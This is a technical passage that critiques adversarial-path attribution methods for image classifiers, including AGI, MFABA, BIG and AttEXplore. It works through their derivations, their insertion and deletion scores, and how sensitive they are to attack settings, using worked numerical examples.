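The right side never changes, so its gradient is 0, and the gradients on the left must cancel. Moving all the false classes to the other side gives

∇fᵗ(x) = −Σ ∇fⁱ(x), summed over all i ≠ t

where t is the true class. For example, if brightening a pixel raises the probability of "koala" at a rate of 0.6, the probabilities of all other classes together must fall at a rate of 0.6. The identity holds exactly for probabilities. It generally fails for the raw scores that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, since those don't have a fixed sum.

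They then explicitly assume that AGI summed over all false classes corresponds to −IG. The identity above doesn't imply this, because it relates gradients at a single input. AGI follows a different path for each false class and collects the true class's gradient along all of them, so the terms that would have to cancel belong to different images.

The minus sign is also wrong under the paper's own definition. Each AGI attribution sums to the true class's probability at the input minus its probability at the adversarial example. This difference is normally positive, and so is the corresponding total for IG. A more fundamental problem is that the relation doesn't include IG's reference point. IG's attributions change with that point, so the summed AGI can't correspond to all of them.

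Completeness holds for each false class if the steps are small, but summing over classes changes the total. If the true class's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on the way to each of 20 false classes, the attributions add up to 20 × 0.5 = 10. Dividing by 20 gives the average drop, and AGI is then similar to averaging over 20 reference points that the attack has chosen.

### AGI's settings and results

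ImageNet has 999 false classes for every photograph, and running an attack for each would take too long. Pan and colleagues sampled 20 of them and set the step size ε to 0.05. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, each step moves every value by about 13 of the 255 levels in an 8-bit image, which is coarse for approximating an integral. Each step needs two gradients, so 20 classes with up to 20 steps each can require 800 gradients. The computation took about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor, or less than a second with the classes run in parallel.

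A test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs compared AGI with the plain gradient and with IG using a black reference. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet152 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.407 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
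| AGI, 1 false class | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

AGI nearly doubles IG's insertion score, but its deletion score, where lower is better, is 1.5 to 2 times IG's. Pan and colleagues discount the deletion result, arguing that low scores are not very informative because removing a few pixels can act like an adversarial attack. They may be right, but the tables would then show AGI ahead on insertion and neither method ahead on deletion, which is less than the significant improvement they claim.

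The plain gradient, which has no reference point and follows no path, achieves about 90% of AGI's improvement over IG in insertion score on InceptionV3 and about 60% on ResNet152. When AGI uses a single false class, it does worse than the plain gradient on InceptionV3. Much of AGI's improvement over IG may therefore come from dropping the black reference rather than from the adversarial search.

Dropping the chosen reference point solves one problem with IG, which cannot attribute importance to black pixels when its reference is black. In one of the paper's examples, IG misses the body of an elephant standing in shadow. AGI's signed steps move a pixel by ε whatever its colour, unless its gradient is exactly zero, so AGI can mark the elephant.

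Another example shows how much the heatmap can depend on the false class. AGI highlighted only the koala when separating it from toilet tissue, but also highlighted part of the tree trunk when separating it from a polecat, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. If this explanation is correct, each heatmap shows what distinguishes the koala from a particular false class, so changing that class changes the comparison, just as changing the reference point would.

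### MFABA and the trapezoid rule

In *MFABA* (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution), Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) simplified the procedure and made it much faster. MFABA runs one attack per image with no target class, altering the image in the direction that increases the network's loss (its error on the original class) until the predicted class changes. According to Zhu and colleagues, aiming at one particular class could miss the closest boundary.

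Write z₀ for the explained image, z₁, z₂, …, zₙ for the images that the attack passes through, gⱼ for the gradient of the loss L at zⱼ, and Δⱼ = zⱼ₊₁ − zⱼ for the step from one image to the next. The derivation starts from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a step using its slope and its curvature:

L(zⱼ₊₁) ≈ L(zⱼ) + gⱼ·Δⱼ + ½ Δⱼ·HⱼΔⱼ

Here Hⱼ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. With 150,000 colour values it has about 22.5 billion entries, so nobody wants to compute it. But HⱼΔⱼ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ. Substituting this gives

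L(zⱼ₊₁) − L(zⱼ) ≈ gⱼ·Δⱼ + ½(gⱼ₊₁ − gⱼ)·Δⱼ = ½(gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁)·Δⱼ

Adding this up over all steps leaves L(zₙ) − L(z₀) on the left, because everything in between cancels. The right side is a sum over pixels as well as steps, and pixel i's part of it is its attribution:

MFABAᵢ = Σⱼ ½(gⱼ,ᵢ + gⱼ₊₁,ᵢ) × (zⱼ₊₁,ᵢ − zⱼ,ᵢ)

This is the trapezoid rule, a standard way to approximate an integral by multiplying the width of each strip under a curve by the average of the heights at its two ends. Here the width is how far the pixel moved and the height is its gradient. MFABA therefore computes the same kind of path integral as AGI, but it follows the path of a different attack and averages the gradients at both ends of each step, while AGI uses only the gradient at the start.

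The difference matters when steps are large. If the output is x₁·x₂, a single step from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1.5) lowers it from 2 to 0.75. The gradient is (2, 1) at the start and (1.5, 0.5) at the end. AGI's rule gives attributions of 1 and 0.5, a total of 1.5, although the output fell by only 1.25. The trapezoid rule gives 0.875 and 0.375, which add up to exactly 1.25.

Zhu and colleagues measured this gap on real networks by comparing MFABA with a version that uses only the first gradient of each step. The error fell from 0.102 to 0.042 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.021 to 0.012 on ImageNet. A decrease is expected, but the exact figures are less certain because the printed formula divides the sum of the attributions by the change in loss, which would give 1 instead of 0 for a perfect result.

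### Does MFABA need expensive second derivatives?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* that MFABA uses higher-order derivatives and requires more computation. Surprisingly, this conflicts with the original MFABA paper, which has the same first author. In that paper, second derivatives appear in the derivation but not in the final formula, which contains only gradients. The attack has already computed all of these gradients except the one at the last image.

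The speed tests also contradict it. They counted how many images each method could explain per second on the same graphics processor:

| Data and network | BIG | AGI | IG | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 24.6 | 137.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.4 | 0.15 | 24.3 | 162.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 6.8 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 0.32 | 0.21 | 10.4 | 40.0 |

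The speed-up of more than 101 times reported in the paper's abstract is relative to BIG on CIFAR-10. MFABA is about 4 to 8 times as fast as IG, mainly because it typically crosses the decision boundary in 3 to 10 steps, while IG evaluates 30 to 200 points. Part of its lead comes from larger batches, because each method processed as many images at once as would fit in memory, and MFABA needs less memory.

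MFABA's scores are less clear-cut. The table compares insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet. For each network, it shows whichever of MFABA's two versions scored better on the insertion test.

| Network | Score | IG | BIG | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Insertion | 0.322 | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.541 |
| Inception-v3 | Deletion | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.147 | 0.291 | 0.370 | 0.324 |
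| ResNet-50 | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| VGG16 | Insertion | 0.097 | 0.227 | 0.291 | 0.286 |
| VGG16 | Deletion | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

MFABA has the best insertion score on one network and trails AGI on the other two, and it has the worst deletion score on all three. Zhu and colleagues consider these results acceptable given the method's speed, which seems reasonable for someone with many images to explain. As in the AGI experiments, all the adversarial methods do better than IG on insertion and worse on deletion.

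However, the scores are not comparable between papers. The plain gradient's insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.279 here but 0.537 in the AGI paper. AGI is far ahead of the plain gradient with the lower figure but barely ahead with the higher one.

### What the user still chooses

Pan and colleagues say that AGI doesn't rely on the choice of a reference point. It does have one, because its attributions add up to a difference between the output at the input and the output at the end of the attack. The user no longer picks that endpoint directly, but picks the settings that produce it:

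| Choice | BIG | AGI | MFABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other class | The nearest one found | A random sample, 20 in the tests | Whichever the attack reaches first |
| The attack | PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner, keeping the closest result | Signed steps towards each false class | Signed steps, or steps along the gradient itself |
| Size limits | Distance of up to 1.1 for the standard ImageNet network | Steps of 0.05 | Steps of 0.01, at most 50 |
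| The path | A straight line with 20 intermediate points | The attack's route | The attack's route |
| The output to explain | The raw class score | The class probability | The class probability |

These choices can matter as much as choosing between a black and a white reference point. In the example with the score min(x₁, 3x₂), BIG's reference point for the input (2, 1) is (2, 0), and BIG gives all the credit to x₂. AGI starts at the same input, where the gradient for x₂ is 0, so its signed steps change only x₁. It ends at (0, 1), which is twice as far from the input as BIG's reference point, and gives all the credit to x₁. MFABA follows the same path and gives the same result. The attributions differ even though all three methods use an input on the decision boundary that the network and the attack determine.

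The type of step used to find the adversarial example also affects the attributions. For example, the linear score 2x₁ − x₂ is 5 at the input (3, 1). MFABA's "sharp" version steps along the gradient and attributes 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, the same as using the nearest point where the score is 0 as the reference. Its "smooth" version takes signed steps, which change both features by the same amount, and attributes 10/3 and 5/3, so the ratio is 2:1 instead of 4:1.

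The choice of which output to explain also matters. Zhu and colleagues describe an attack that changes the raw scores of classes A, B and C from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The prediction changes from C to B even though C's raw score rises. Attributions for that score would add up to a negative number, as if the image's original features had counted against C. C's probability falls from about 0.356 to 0.338, so attributions for the probability would add up to a positive number. For this reason they attribute the probability, although their derivation uses the loss.

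Using gradients to find the reference also reintroduces the saturation problem. Suppose f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is the probability of a class, and the decision boundary is where f(x) = 0.5. At x = 2 the gradient is exactly 0, so signed steps don't move the input, and both AGI and MFABA return 0. BIG as defined would find the boundary at x = 0.5 and return 0.5, but the attacks that search for the boundary also use gradients. This failure may be rare in practice, because a trained network's gradient is rarely exactly zero and taking the sign makes even a tiny gradient usable.

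For these reasons, an adversarial reference is better described as a computed reference than as no reference. It removes the hidden-colour problem, and two people who use the same attack with the same settings and random sample will get the same reference. But an input can have more than one adversarial example, and how good an example the attack finds affects the scores. In 2025, Morasso and colleagues rejected gradient-based attacks for locating reference points on the boundary because they considered the attacks too imprecise.

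An input can be compared with another class without an attack. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains classifiers for whole-slide images, which are tissue scans processed as collections of small patches. For a slide with a tumour, it samples the reference patches from real slides without one. These patches contain no attack pattern and should resemble the training data. But they come from different tissue, so x − x′ also includes every other difference between the slides.

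## What makes an adversarial example good or bad for attribution?

A successful attack does not settle the attributions, even for a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier picks class A when this score is positive:

s(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2

At the input (2, 0.5), the score is 6. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the attributions, 3(x₁ − x₁′) and 4(x₂ − x₂′), depend on the reference point x′ but not on the path.

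| Reference point | Coordinates | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest boundary point in a straight line | (1.28, −0.46) | 2.16 | 3.84 | 36 to 64 |
| Boundary point reached by equal-sized signed steps | (1.14, −0.36) | 2.57 | 3.43 | 43 to 57 |
| Boundary point reached by changing x₂ alone | (2, −1) | 0 | 6 | 0 to 100 |
| All zeros | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 75 to 25 |

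The last row adds up to 8 because the score at (0, 0) is −2. The other three reference points all score 0, and each is the nearest boundary point under a different measure of distance. The first minimises straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the second the largest change to any one feature, and the third the sum of the changes. Defining the reference point as "the closest adversarial example" therefore requires choosing a measure, and x₁'s share ranges from 0 to 43% depending on that choice.

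Once the measure is fixed, the quality of the example depends on the search. The search may fail to change the predicted class, find an example farther away than necessary, take steps that are too coarse, or get stuck.

### Whether the class changes, and to what

AGI and MFABA, like BIG, return attributions even if the attack fails. Their published procedures stop at the step limit and return whatever they have added up so far. The user can't tell from the heatmap that this has happened.

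In the linear example, MFABA's published settings (at most 50 signed steps of 0.01) lower the score by 0.07 per step, so the search stops at 2.5, well short of the boundary. The attributions, 1.5 and 2, add up to 3.5 instead of 6. Their split is still 43 to 57 because the gradient is constant. In a deep network, the gradient can vary along the path, so including the part the search never reached could have shifted attribution to other features.

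An attack's success rate depends on how far it may move the input. BIG's success rate on ImageNet in 2021 was 72.1% for a standard ResNet50 with a maximum distance of 1.1. Wang and colleagues allowed a distance of 6 for a network trained to resist Euclidean changes of up to 3, and still found no adversarial example for about a quarter of the photographs. The main papers on AGI and MFABA give no success rates.

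The class that the attack reaches also matters. AGI averages out this dependence by attacking towards several randomly chosen false classes, and Pan and colleagues measured in 2021 how the insertion score changes with their number:

| False classes | InceptionV3 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.489 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.503 |

They conclude that the score converges, because the gain per added class falls from about 0.014 to about 0.003 on InceptionV3. But on that network, doubling the number of classes from 5 to 10 adds 0.029, and doubling it again to 20 adds another 0.029. On ResNet152, each doubling adds 0.014. Since the gain per doubling isn't shrinking, 20 classes out of 999 may be too few.

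### Why nobody can compute the nearest example

Finding the nearest boundary point within one linear region of a ReLU network is easy, but there can be too many regions to check one by one. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs can correspond to a different region. With 100 ReLUs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰, and image classifiers have far more ReLUs. Many patterns never occur, and a good search can rule out others without checking them, but in the worst case the search time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

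Finding the nearest boundary point is NP-hard because ReLUs can act as logical switches. A network can be built so that its decision boundary comes within a given distance of an input only if a certain logic puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding the nearest boundary point would also solve such puzzles. Wang and colleagues note that the task is the same as certifying a network's robustness. The distance to the nearest boundary point determines how large a change the prediction can withstand.

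The distance to the adversarial example an attack finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest one. The table gives the average distances that BIG found with one attack and with two.

| Data and network | PGD alone | PGD and Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 0.549 | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, robust | 2.870 | 2.617 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.412 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 1.288 | 1.096 |

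Adding the third attack, AutoPGD, did not reduce any of these averages. The large gain on the standard CIFAR-10 network may partly come from PGD's distance limits there, which ran from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. PGD tends to move the full distance allowed, so it would rarely produce an example as close as 0.120.

On the standard ImageNet network, the attacks agree almost exactly. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they all follow gradients from the same image, so they can all miss the same piece of the boundary. AGI and MFABA both do this with the score min(x₁, 3x₂).

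### How much nearness matters

Small changes to every colour value can move an image a long way. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. AGI's signed step of 0.05 changes all of them, so its Euclidean length is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. MFABA's signed steps of 0.01 each have a length of about 3.9. If colours run from 0 to 1 in all three methods, AGI's first step goes about 35 times as far as BIG's average example on the standard ImageNet network, so AGI and BIG explore very different neighbourhoods of the photograph. The long Euclidean distance doesn't make signed steps a bad attack, because they are meant to limit the largest change to any single value.

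Some evidence favors the shorter distance. In 2025, Morasso and colleagues plotted the gradients for their near and far boundary points. The gradient from the near point declined steadily, while the one from the far point peaked again at the second crossing. The pattern of signs was the same for data with three features as for data with two, though positive signs are weak evidence of accuracy.

Using the nearest boundary point can also make attributions unstable. For min(x₁, 3x₂) at the input (1.01, 1), the nearest boundary point is (1.01, 0), so BIG attributes the whole output to x₂. At (0.99, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0, 1), so BIG attributes it all to x₁. The attribution switches between two nearly identical inputs even though the search finds the nearest boundary point both times. Near such a tie, it can also switch if the attack finds a boundary point 2% farther away than the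 nearest one. BIG's average distance does not show how often this happens.

### Coarse steps and stalled searches

AGI and MFABA use the steps of the attack as the steps of the integral, so an attack that crosses the decision boundary in few steps gives them fewer points to sum over. BIG integrates along a straight line and can use any number of points on it, regardless of the steps the attack took.

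To see the drawback, suppose the network turns the linear score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and signed steps move the input from (2, 0.5) to (1, −0.5). The score falls from 6 to −1 and the probability from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.729. The attributions should add up to this drop, but the error under AGI's rule and MFABA's trapezoid rule depends on the number of steps.

| Number of equal steps | Total with AGI's rule | Total with the trapezoid rule |
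|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.697 |
| 2 | 0.254 | 0.594 |
| 10 | 0.657 | 0.725 |

With a single step, AGI's rule uses only the gradient at the input, where the probability is saturated, and misses 98% of the drop. The trapezoid rule does well with one step by luck, since two steps give a worse result. All three rows have the same endpoint, so a good adversarial example does not guarantee good attributions.

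Sundararajan and colleagues already called for sufficiently small intervals in IG, and the completeness check also works here. Zhu and colleagues' 2023 MFABA paper applied this check to CIFAR-10 and found that averaging both gradients cut the error from 0.261 to 0.012. The result is plausible, but the unrounded second figure, 0.01165, also appears for a different network on ImageNet, so one of the two may be a copying error.

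Pan and colleagues point out that a search can also stall at a local maximum of a false class's probability, where every small change to the input lowers that probability even though the model would predict the class farther away. Ordinary gradient steps shrink to zero as they approach the maximum. Signed steps keep their full length, which helps if one step is long enough to cross the dip beyond the maximum. Otherwise, the search moves back and forth until it reaches the step limit.

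Bouncing does more harm than wasting time. Suppose there are two classes and one feature, and near the input x = 0 the true class's probability is

p(x) = 0.6 + 10(x − 0.125)²

The false class's probability peaks at 0.4, so it never becomes the predicted class. AGI moves the image in steps of 0.05, to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and then back and forth between 0.10 and 0.15. The slope of p is −0.5 at 0.10 and +0.5 at 0.15. AGI's rule therefore adds 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the attribution on each round trip, although the image ends up where it was. After 20 steps the attribution is 0.65, while the true class's probability has dropped by only 0.15. A higher step limit would make the attribution even larger.

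The trapezoid rule avoids this flaw because the step out and the step back use the same average gradient with opposite signs. They cancel, leaving an attribution of 0.15. MFABA's way of adding up gradients is clearly better than AGI's for stalled searches, even though neither search has found an adversarial example.

### Aggressive and non-aggressive samples

Zhu and colleagues propose a criterion that also covers the images on the way to the adversarial example. They call an image x′ *aggressive* if it meets two conditions:

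L(x′) > L(x) and ‖x − x′‖ < ε

Here L is the network's loss and ε is a limit on the distance. The network has a higher loss on an aggressive image than on the explained image x, but the predicted class doesn't have to change.

Zhu and colleagues use the definition to criticise straight paths. BIG's line runs from x to an adversarial example with a higher loss, but the loss need not rise all the way along it. Every point on the line is at least as close to x as the endpoint is, so if the endpoint is aggressive, another point can be non-aggressive only by failing the first condition, which means its loss is no higher than the loss at x.

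Suppose the loss is 1.0 at the input, falls to 0.8 along the line, climbs back to 1.0 and then rises to 2.0. If we integrate the gradient of the loss, the attributions from the stretch below 1.0 add up to zero, because the loss is the same at both ends. The stretch shifts credit between pixels without changing the total. Leaving it out therefore preserves completeness, since the remaining attributions still add up to the full rise from 1.0 to 2.0. This does not show that the credit it shifted was wrong, because the network does respond to those pixels there.

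Zhu and colleagues removed the non-aggressive images from a straight path and compared the heatmaps with and without them. They judged the heatmaps without these images to be better and concluded that non-aggressive images disturb the attribution. Their only evidence is pictures, one pair in the main text and more in the appendix, with no insertion or deletion scores. They also did not remove an equal number of aggressive images as a control, so a cleaner heatmap could partly result from summing fewer gradients.

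The experiment also can't show whether more aggressive images give better attributions, because its definition of aggressive is binary. An image that raises the loss by 0.001 counts the same as one far across the boundary. Testing this would require grouping images by how much they raise the loss and scoring the attributions from each group.

In a related comparison, Zhu and colleagues built versions of MFABA that treat the images on the attack's route as lying on a straight line, spaced either by the distance travelled or by their projection onto the line. They report, again from heatmaps, that the results resemble BIG's but have less noise. An image on the route can also be unsuitable for reasons other than its loss. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (2024) argues that many of these images may be unlike the training data.

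### Training the network against attacks

The network affects how much the search matters. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images to fool the network as it learns, and train it to classify the altered copies correctly. Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 with three trained this way on ImageNet. For one, the changes had a Euclidean length of up to 3. For the other two, each colour value could change by up to 4 and 8 levels out of 255, respectively. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between two maps for the same photograph.

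| Maps compared | Standard | Length up to 3 | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input and at the boundary | 8.48 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 1.61 |
| IG and AGI | 13.52 | 0.36 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| IG and BIG | 17.07 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.45 |

Their explanation is that adversarial training smooths the decision boundary. Neighbouring segments then have nearly the same orientation, so the gradient at the image is a good indication of how all of them are oriented. The starting point of the path therefore matters less, and IG with a black reference should resemble BIG.

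Adversarial training reduces one factor in the bound behind this account, λ, but increases the other, the distance to the boundary. The average distance rose from 0.548 to 2.617, so the bound improves only if λ falls to less than about a fifth of its value for the standard network. The measured differences suggest that λ fell much further, since the average difference between the gradients divided by the average distance is about 15 for the standard network and 0.16 for the robust one.

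Yet smaller gradients alone could produce these figures, even if the boundary did not become smoother. Dividing all of the standard network's class scores by 25 would leave every prediction and the boundary unchanged, but it would shrink all gradients to a twenty-fifth and reduce the distance between IG and BIG from 17.07 to 0.68, about what adversarial training achieved. To separate the two effects, we would need to compare the directions of the maps, or rescale them to equal length before measuring the distance.

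Other results in the same paper suggest that scale explains part of the drop. BIG's lead over IG in localisation was larger on the robust network than on the standard one, both in overlap with the object's box (0.06) and in the share of positive attribution inside it. If IG could replace BIG on a robust network, the two should get nearly the same localisation scores there.

They also smoothed a standard network without retraining it, by averaging its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image. They then searched for a change that altered the prediction for more than 90% of the copies. Across 500 photographs, the averaged gradients before and after this change became more alike as the noise increased. This method avoids comparing two differently trained networks, but averaging also shrinks gradients, so the problem of scale remains. The accompanying theorem covers only the function ReLU(w·x).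 After smoothing, this function's gradient points along w at every input, so the theorem cannot show whether smoothing improves the gradient's direction.

### What the correlation leaves open

Wang and colleagues also tested whether maps closer to their boundary versions locate objects better. For each photograph, they measured how close the two maps were on the standard ResNet50 and correlated this with the localisation scores of IG or the plain gradient.

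| Maps compared | Overlap with the box | Share of positive attribution in the box | Positive share of attribution in the box | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input and at the boundary | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| IG and AGI | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| IG and BIG | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The first two columns support the account moderately. A correlation of 0.35 means closeness accounts for about 12% of the variation in overlap between photographs, and 0.46 corresponds to only 21%. The other two columns offer little or no support.

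The correlation compares photographs within one network, so it cannot show that adversarial training improves attributions. Some photographs may be easy, such as those of a large object on a plain background, which could give the network both a simple boundary and a heatmap that falls inside the box without either causing the other. If heatmaps were good because they pointed toward the nearest boundary segment, taking the gradient at the boundary instead of at the input should have improved the box scores, but all three were unchanged on the standard network.

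Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests other explanations for the cleaner maps of robust networks. These networks may rely on features that small changes cannot destroy and that people find easier to recognise, and their gradients may line up more closely with the image itself. All of these explanations could be true at once, and under any of them a robust network may use different evidence from a standard one. A developer who retrains a network to get clearer heatmaps therefore learns little about how the original network worked, because the heatmaps explain the retrained one.

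### Changing only the attack

A direct test of adversarial sample quality would keep the network and image fixed, change one attack setting, and measure how much the attributions change. Few studies seem to have done this, even since 2025. Morasso and colleagues varied the boundary point, but they used only artificial data and did not run an attack. The closest test on photographs is from December 2024, when Zhu and colleagues varied the settings of AttEXplore+, a framework that can collect its gradients from any of several attacks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks.

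They ran each attack with three random seeds and concluded that the attributions are stable because the insertion and deletion scores hardly changed. But the scores are averages over many photographs, and different attribution maps can have similar scores. If a classifier can recognize a car from either of its two visible wheels, a map that marks the left wheel can score the same as one that marks the right. Changing the seed could therefore move the attribution from one wheel to the other without changing the average score.

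They also tested limits of 8, 16 and 24 on how much each pixel could change. Larger limits mostly improved both scores, though AttEXplore, the original version of the method, got worse on the three convolutional networks. In the attack they describe, the step size is the limit divided by the number of steps, so raising the limit also makes the steps larger. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a stronger attack from the effect of wider spacing along its path.

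The choice of attack made a larger difference than the seed, even between PGD and the similar Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which lacks the random shift that PGD usually adds at the start. PGD gave better insertion and deletion scores than BIM on all five networks. Its insertion score was only 0.001 higher on Inception-v3 but 0.084 higher on MaxViT-T, a vision transformer, where BIM scored 0.457 and PGD scored 0.540.

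## Do transferable or very small perturbations give better attributions?

AGI and MFABA collect gradients at whatever images their attack produces. In 2024, one research group published two methods that control which images the attack produces. AttEXplore searches for adversarial examples that would also fool other networks. Local Attribution (LA) keeps every image close to the one being explained, so the network's output class should not change.

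### Why an example should fool several networks

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AttEXplore*, point out that most training photographs lie far from the decision boundary, so training does little to determine exactly where the boundary runs. An adversarial example just across it may depend on a quirk of one network. Attackers have the same problem when they can't inspect the network they want to fool. They compute the example on a substitute network and hope it also crosses the target's boundary. An example that does is called transferable. Zhu and colleagues used the gradients from an existing attack designed for transferability to compute attributions.

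AttEXplore needs no second network because, Zhu and colleagues argue, changing the input can substitute for changing the network's weights. In their example, a linear model with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 4) outputs 11. Setting either the first weight or the first feature to 0 changes the output to 8.

The same argument applies to any linear operation M on the image, because most networks begin by computing Wx + b, and W(Mx) = (WM)x. Giving the network the altered image is therefore the same as giving the original image to a network with an altered first layer. Only the first layer changes, whereas two separately trained networks differ in every layer. So AttEXplore explores close variants of one network, which is a much weaker test than fooling an independently trained one.

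### Noise in the frequency domain

AttEXplore alters images with the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry brightness and coarse shape, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the current image and add random noise to each. A setting called ε controls the strength of this noise.
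2. Transform each copy, multiply the strength of every wave by a random number close to 1, and transform it back.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each copy and average the results. Call the average g.
4. Add η × sign(g) × g to the attributions, where η is the step size, and move the image by η × sign(g).

With the published settings of ten steps and 20 copies, one explanation takes 200 gradients.

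Because sign(g) × g is the absolute value of g, AttEXplore adds up the magnitudes of averaged gradients, so no attribution can be negative. For the linear score 2x₁ − x₂, both features get positive attributions in the ratio 2 to 1 at every input. The heatmap shows how sensitive the network is to each pixel, but not whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

Averaging over noisy copies can credit a feature whose gradient is 0 at the input. With the score min(x₁, 3x₂) at the input (2, 1), AGI and MFABA give x₂ no credit because its gradient is 0 there. Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features puts about 6% of the copies where x₂ determines the score. The average gradient is then about (0.94, 0.17), so x₂ gets 15% of the credit in the first step. But the split depends on the strength of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the average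 is about (0.74, 0.79), and x₂ gets more than half.

The published settings leave it unclear how strong the noise was. Zhu and colleagues list a standard deviation of 16 for the random numbers in step 2, which, if taken literally, would reverse the sign of nearly half the waves. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) re-implemented AttEXplore with a standard deviation of 16/255, or about 0.06. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this changes a typical value by about 0.03, while the ordinary noise from step 1 changes it by about 0.19. That version of AttEXplore is close to SmoothGrad applied along an attack's route, and its use of the frequency domain makes little difference.

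### AttEXplore's results

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AttEXplore beat AGI on both insertion and deletion scores for all three convolutional networks. Its insertion score was 0.473 against 0.424 on Inception-v3, 0.420 against 0.380 on ResNet-50, and 0.319 against 0.259 on VGG-16. Its deletion scores were about 0.001 to 0.005 worse than IG's, a much smaller gap than AGI's. On VGG-16, its insertion score was barely higher than the 0.317 scored by Grad-CAM, an older method that computes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal layers without any attack.

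Increasing the number of copies from 10 to 60 raised the insertion score by at most 0.008 and made deletion slightly worse. Stronger noise helped more, with the insertion score rising by 0.010 to 0.024 when ε increased from 8 to 48. This conflicts with the decline the group later reported for AttEXplore on the same networks, but the later paper describes ε as a limit on the attack, so the two experiments may not have varied the same thing.

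Yavari and colleagues confirmed independently, on five networks, that AttEXplore beats AGI on insertion, but they found a much smaller speed advantage. AttEXplore was 3.7 times as fast as AGI in their re-implementation, which is consistent with its using 200 gradients to AGI's 800. Zhu and colleagues had measured 47 images per second for AttEXplore and 0.9 for AGI, a factor of more than 50.

The two papers also disagree about the axioms. Zhu and colleagues claim that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. Yavari and colleagues, whose own method uses the same sum, derive weaker results. In their derivation, the attributions add up only approximately to the change in loss, and only if the steps are small and the average gradient over the copies is close to the gradient at the image. Two equivalent networks get the same attributions only if the random draws are the same.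 Sensitivity doesn't follow, because it concerns an input and a reference point that differ in one feature, and the attack changes many features at once.

### Ten attacks instead of one

In December 2024, Zhu and colleagues replaced the frequency-based attack with other attacks from the literature on transferability. They describe ten and publish scores for eight, as well as for the simple attack BIM. The table gives insertion scores for some of them.

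| Source of the gradients | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.406 | 0.271 | 0.216 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| PGD | 0.407 | 0.302 | 0.242 | 0.540 | 0.367 |
| MIM | 0.419 | 0.286 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| SIA | 0.395 | 0.287 | 0.211 | 0.455 | 0.361 |
| AttEXplore's own attack | 0.461 | 0.412 | 0.303 | 0.588 | 0.472 |
| MIG | 0.534 | 0.435 | 0.349 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
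| GRA | 0.497 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 0.636 | 0.410 |

MIM carries momentum from earlier steps. SIA applies random transformations that preserve the image's structure. GRA combines the gradient at the image with gradients at random neighbours. MIG uses IG attributions instead of the plain gradient.

AttEXplore++ is the best-scoring attack for each network. Zhu and colleagues report that it improves on AttEXplore by 7.57% on average and on the other methods by 32.62%. They don't explain the calculation, and the published insertion scores give a mean improvement over AttEXplore of about 10%. The 32.62% figure is an average over all rivals, including weak ones. On MaxViT-T, SmoothGrad beats AttEXplore++ on both insertion (0.643 against 0.637) and deletion (0.112 against 0.175) without using an attack.

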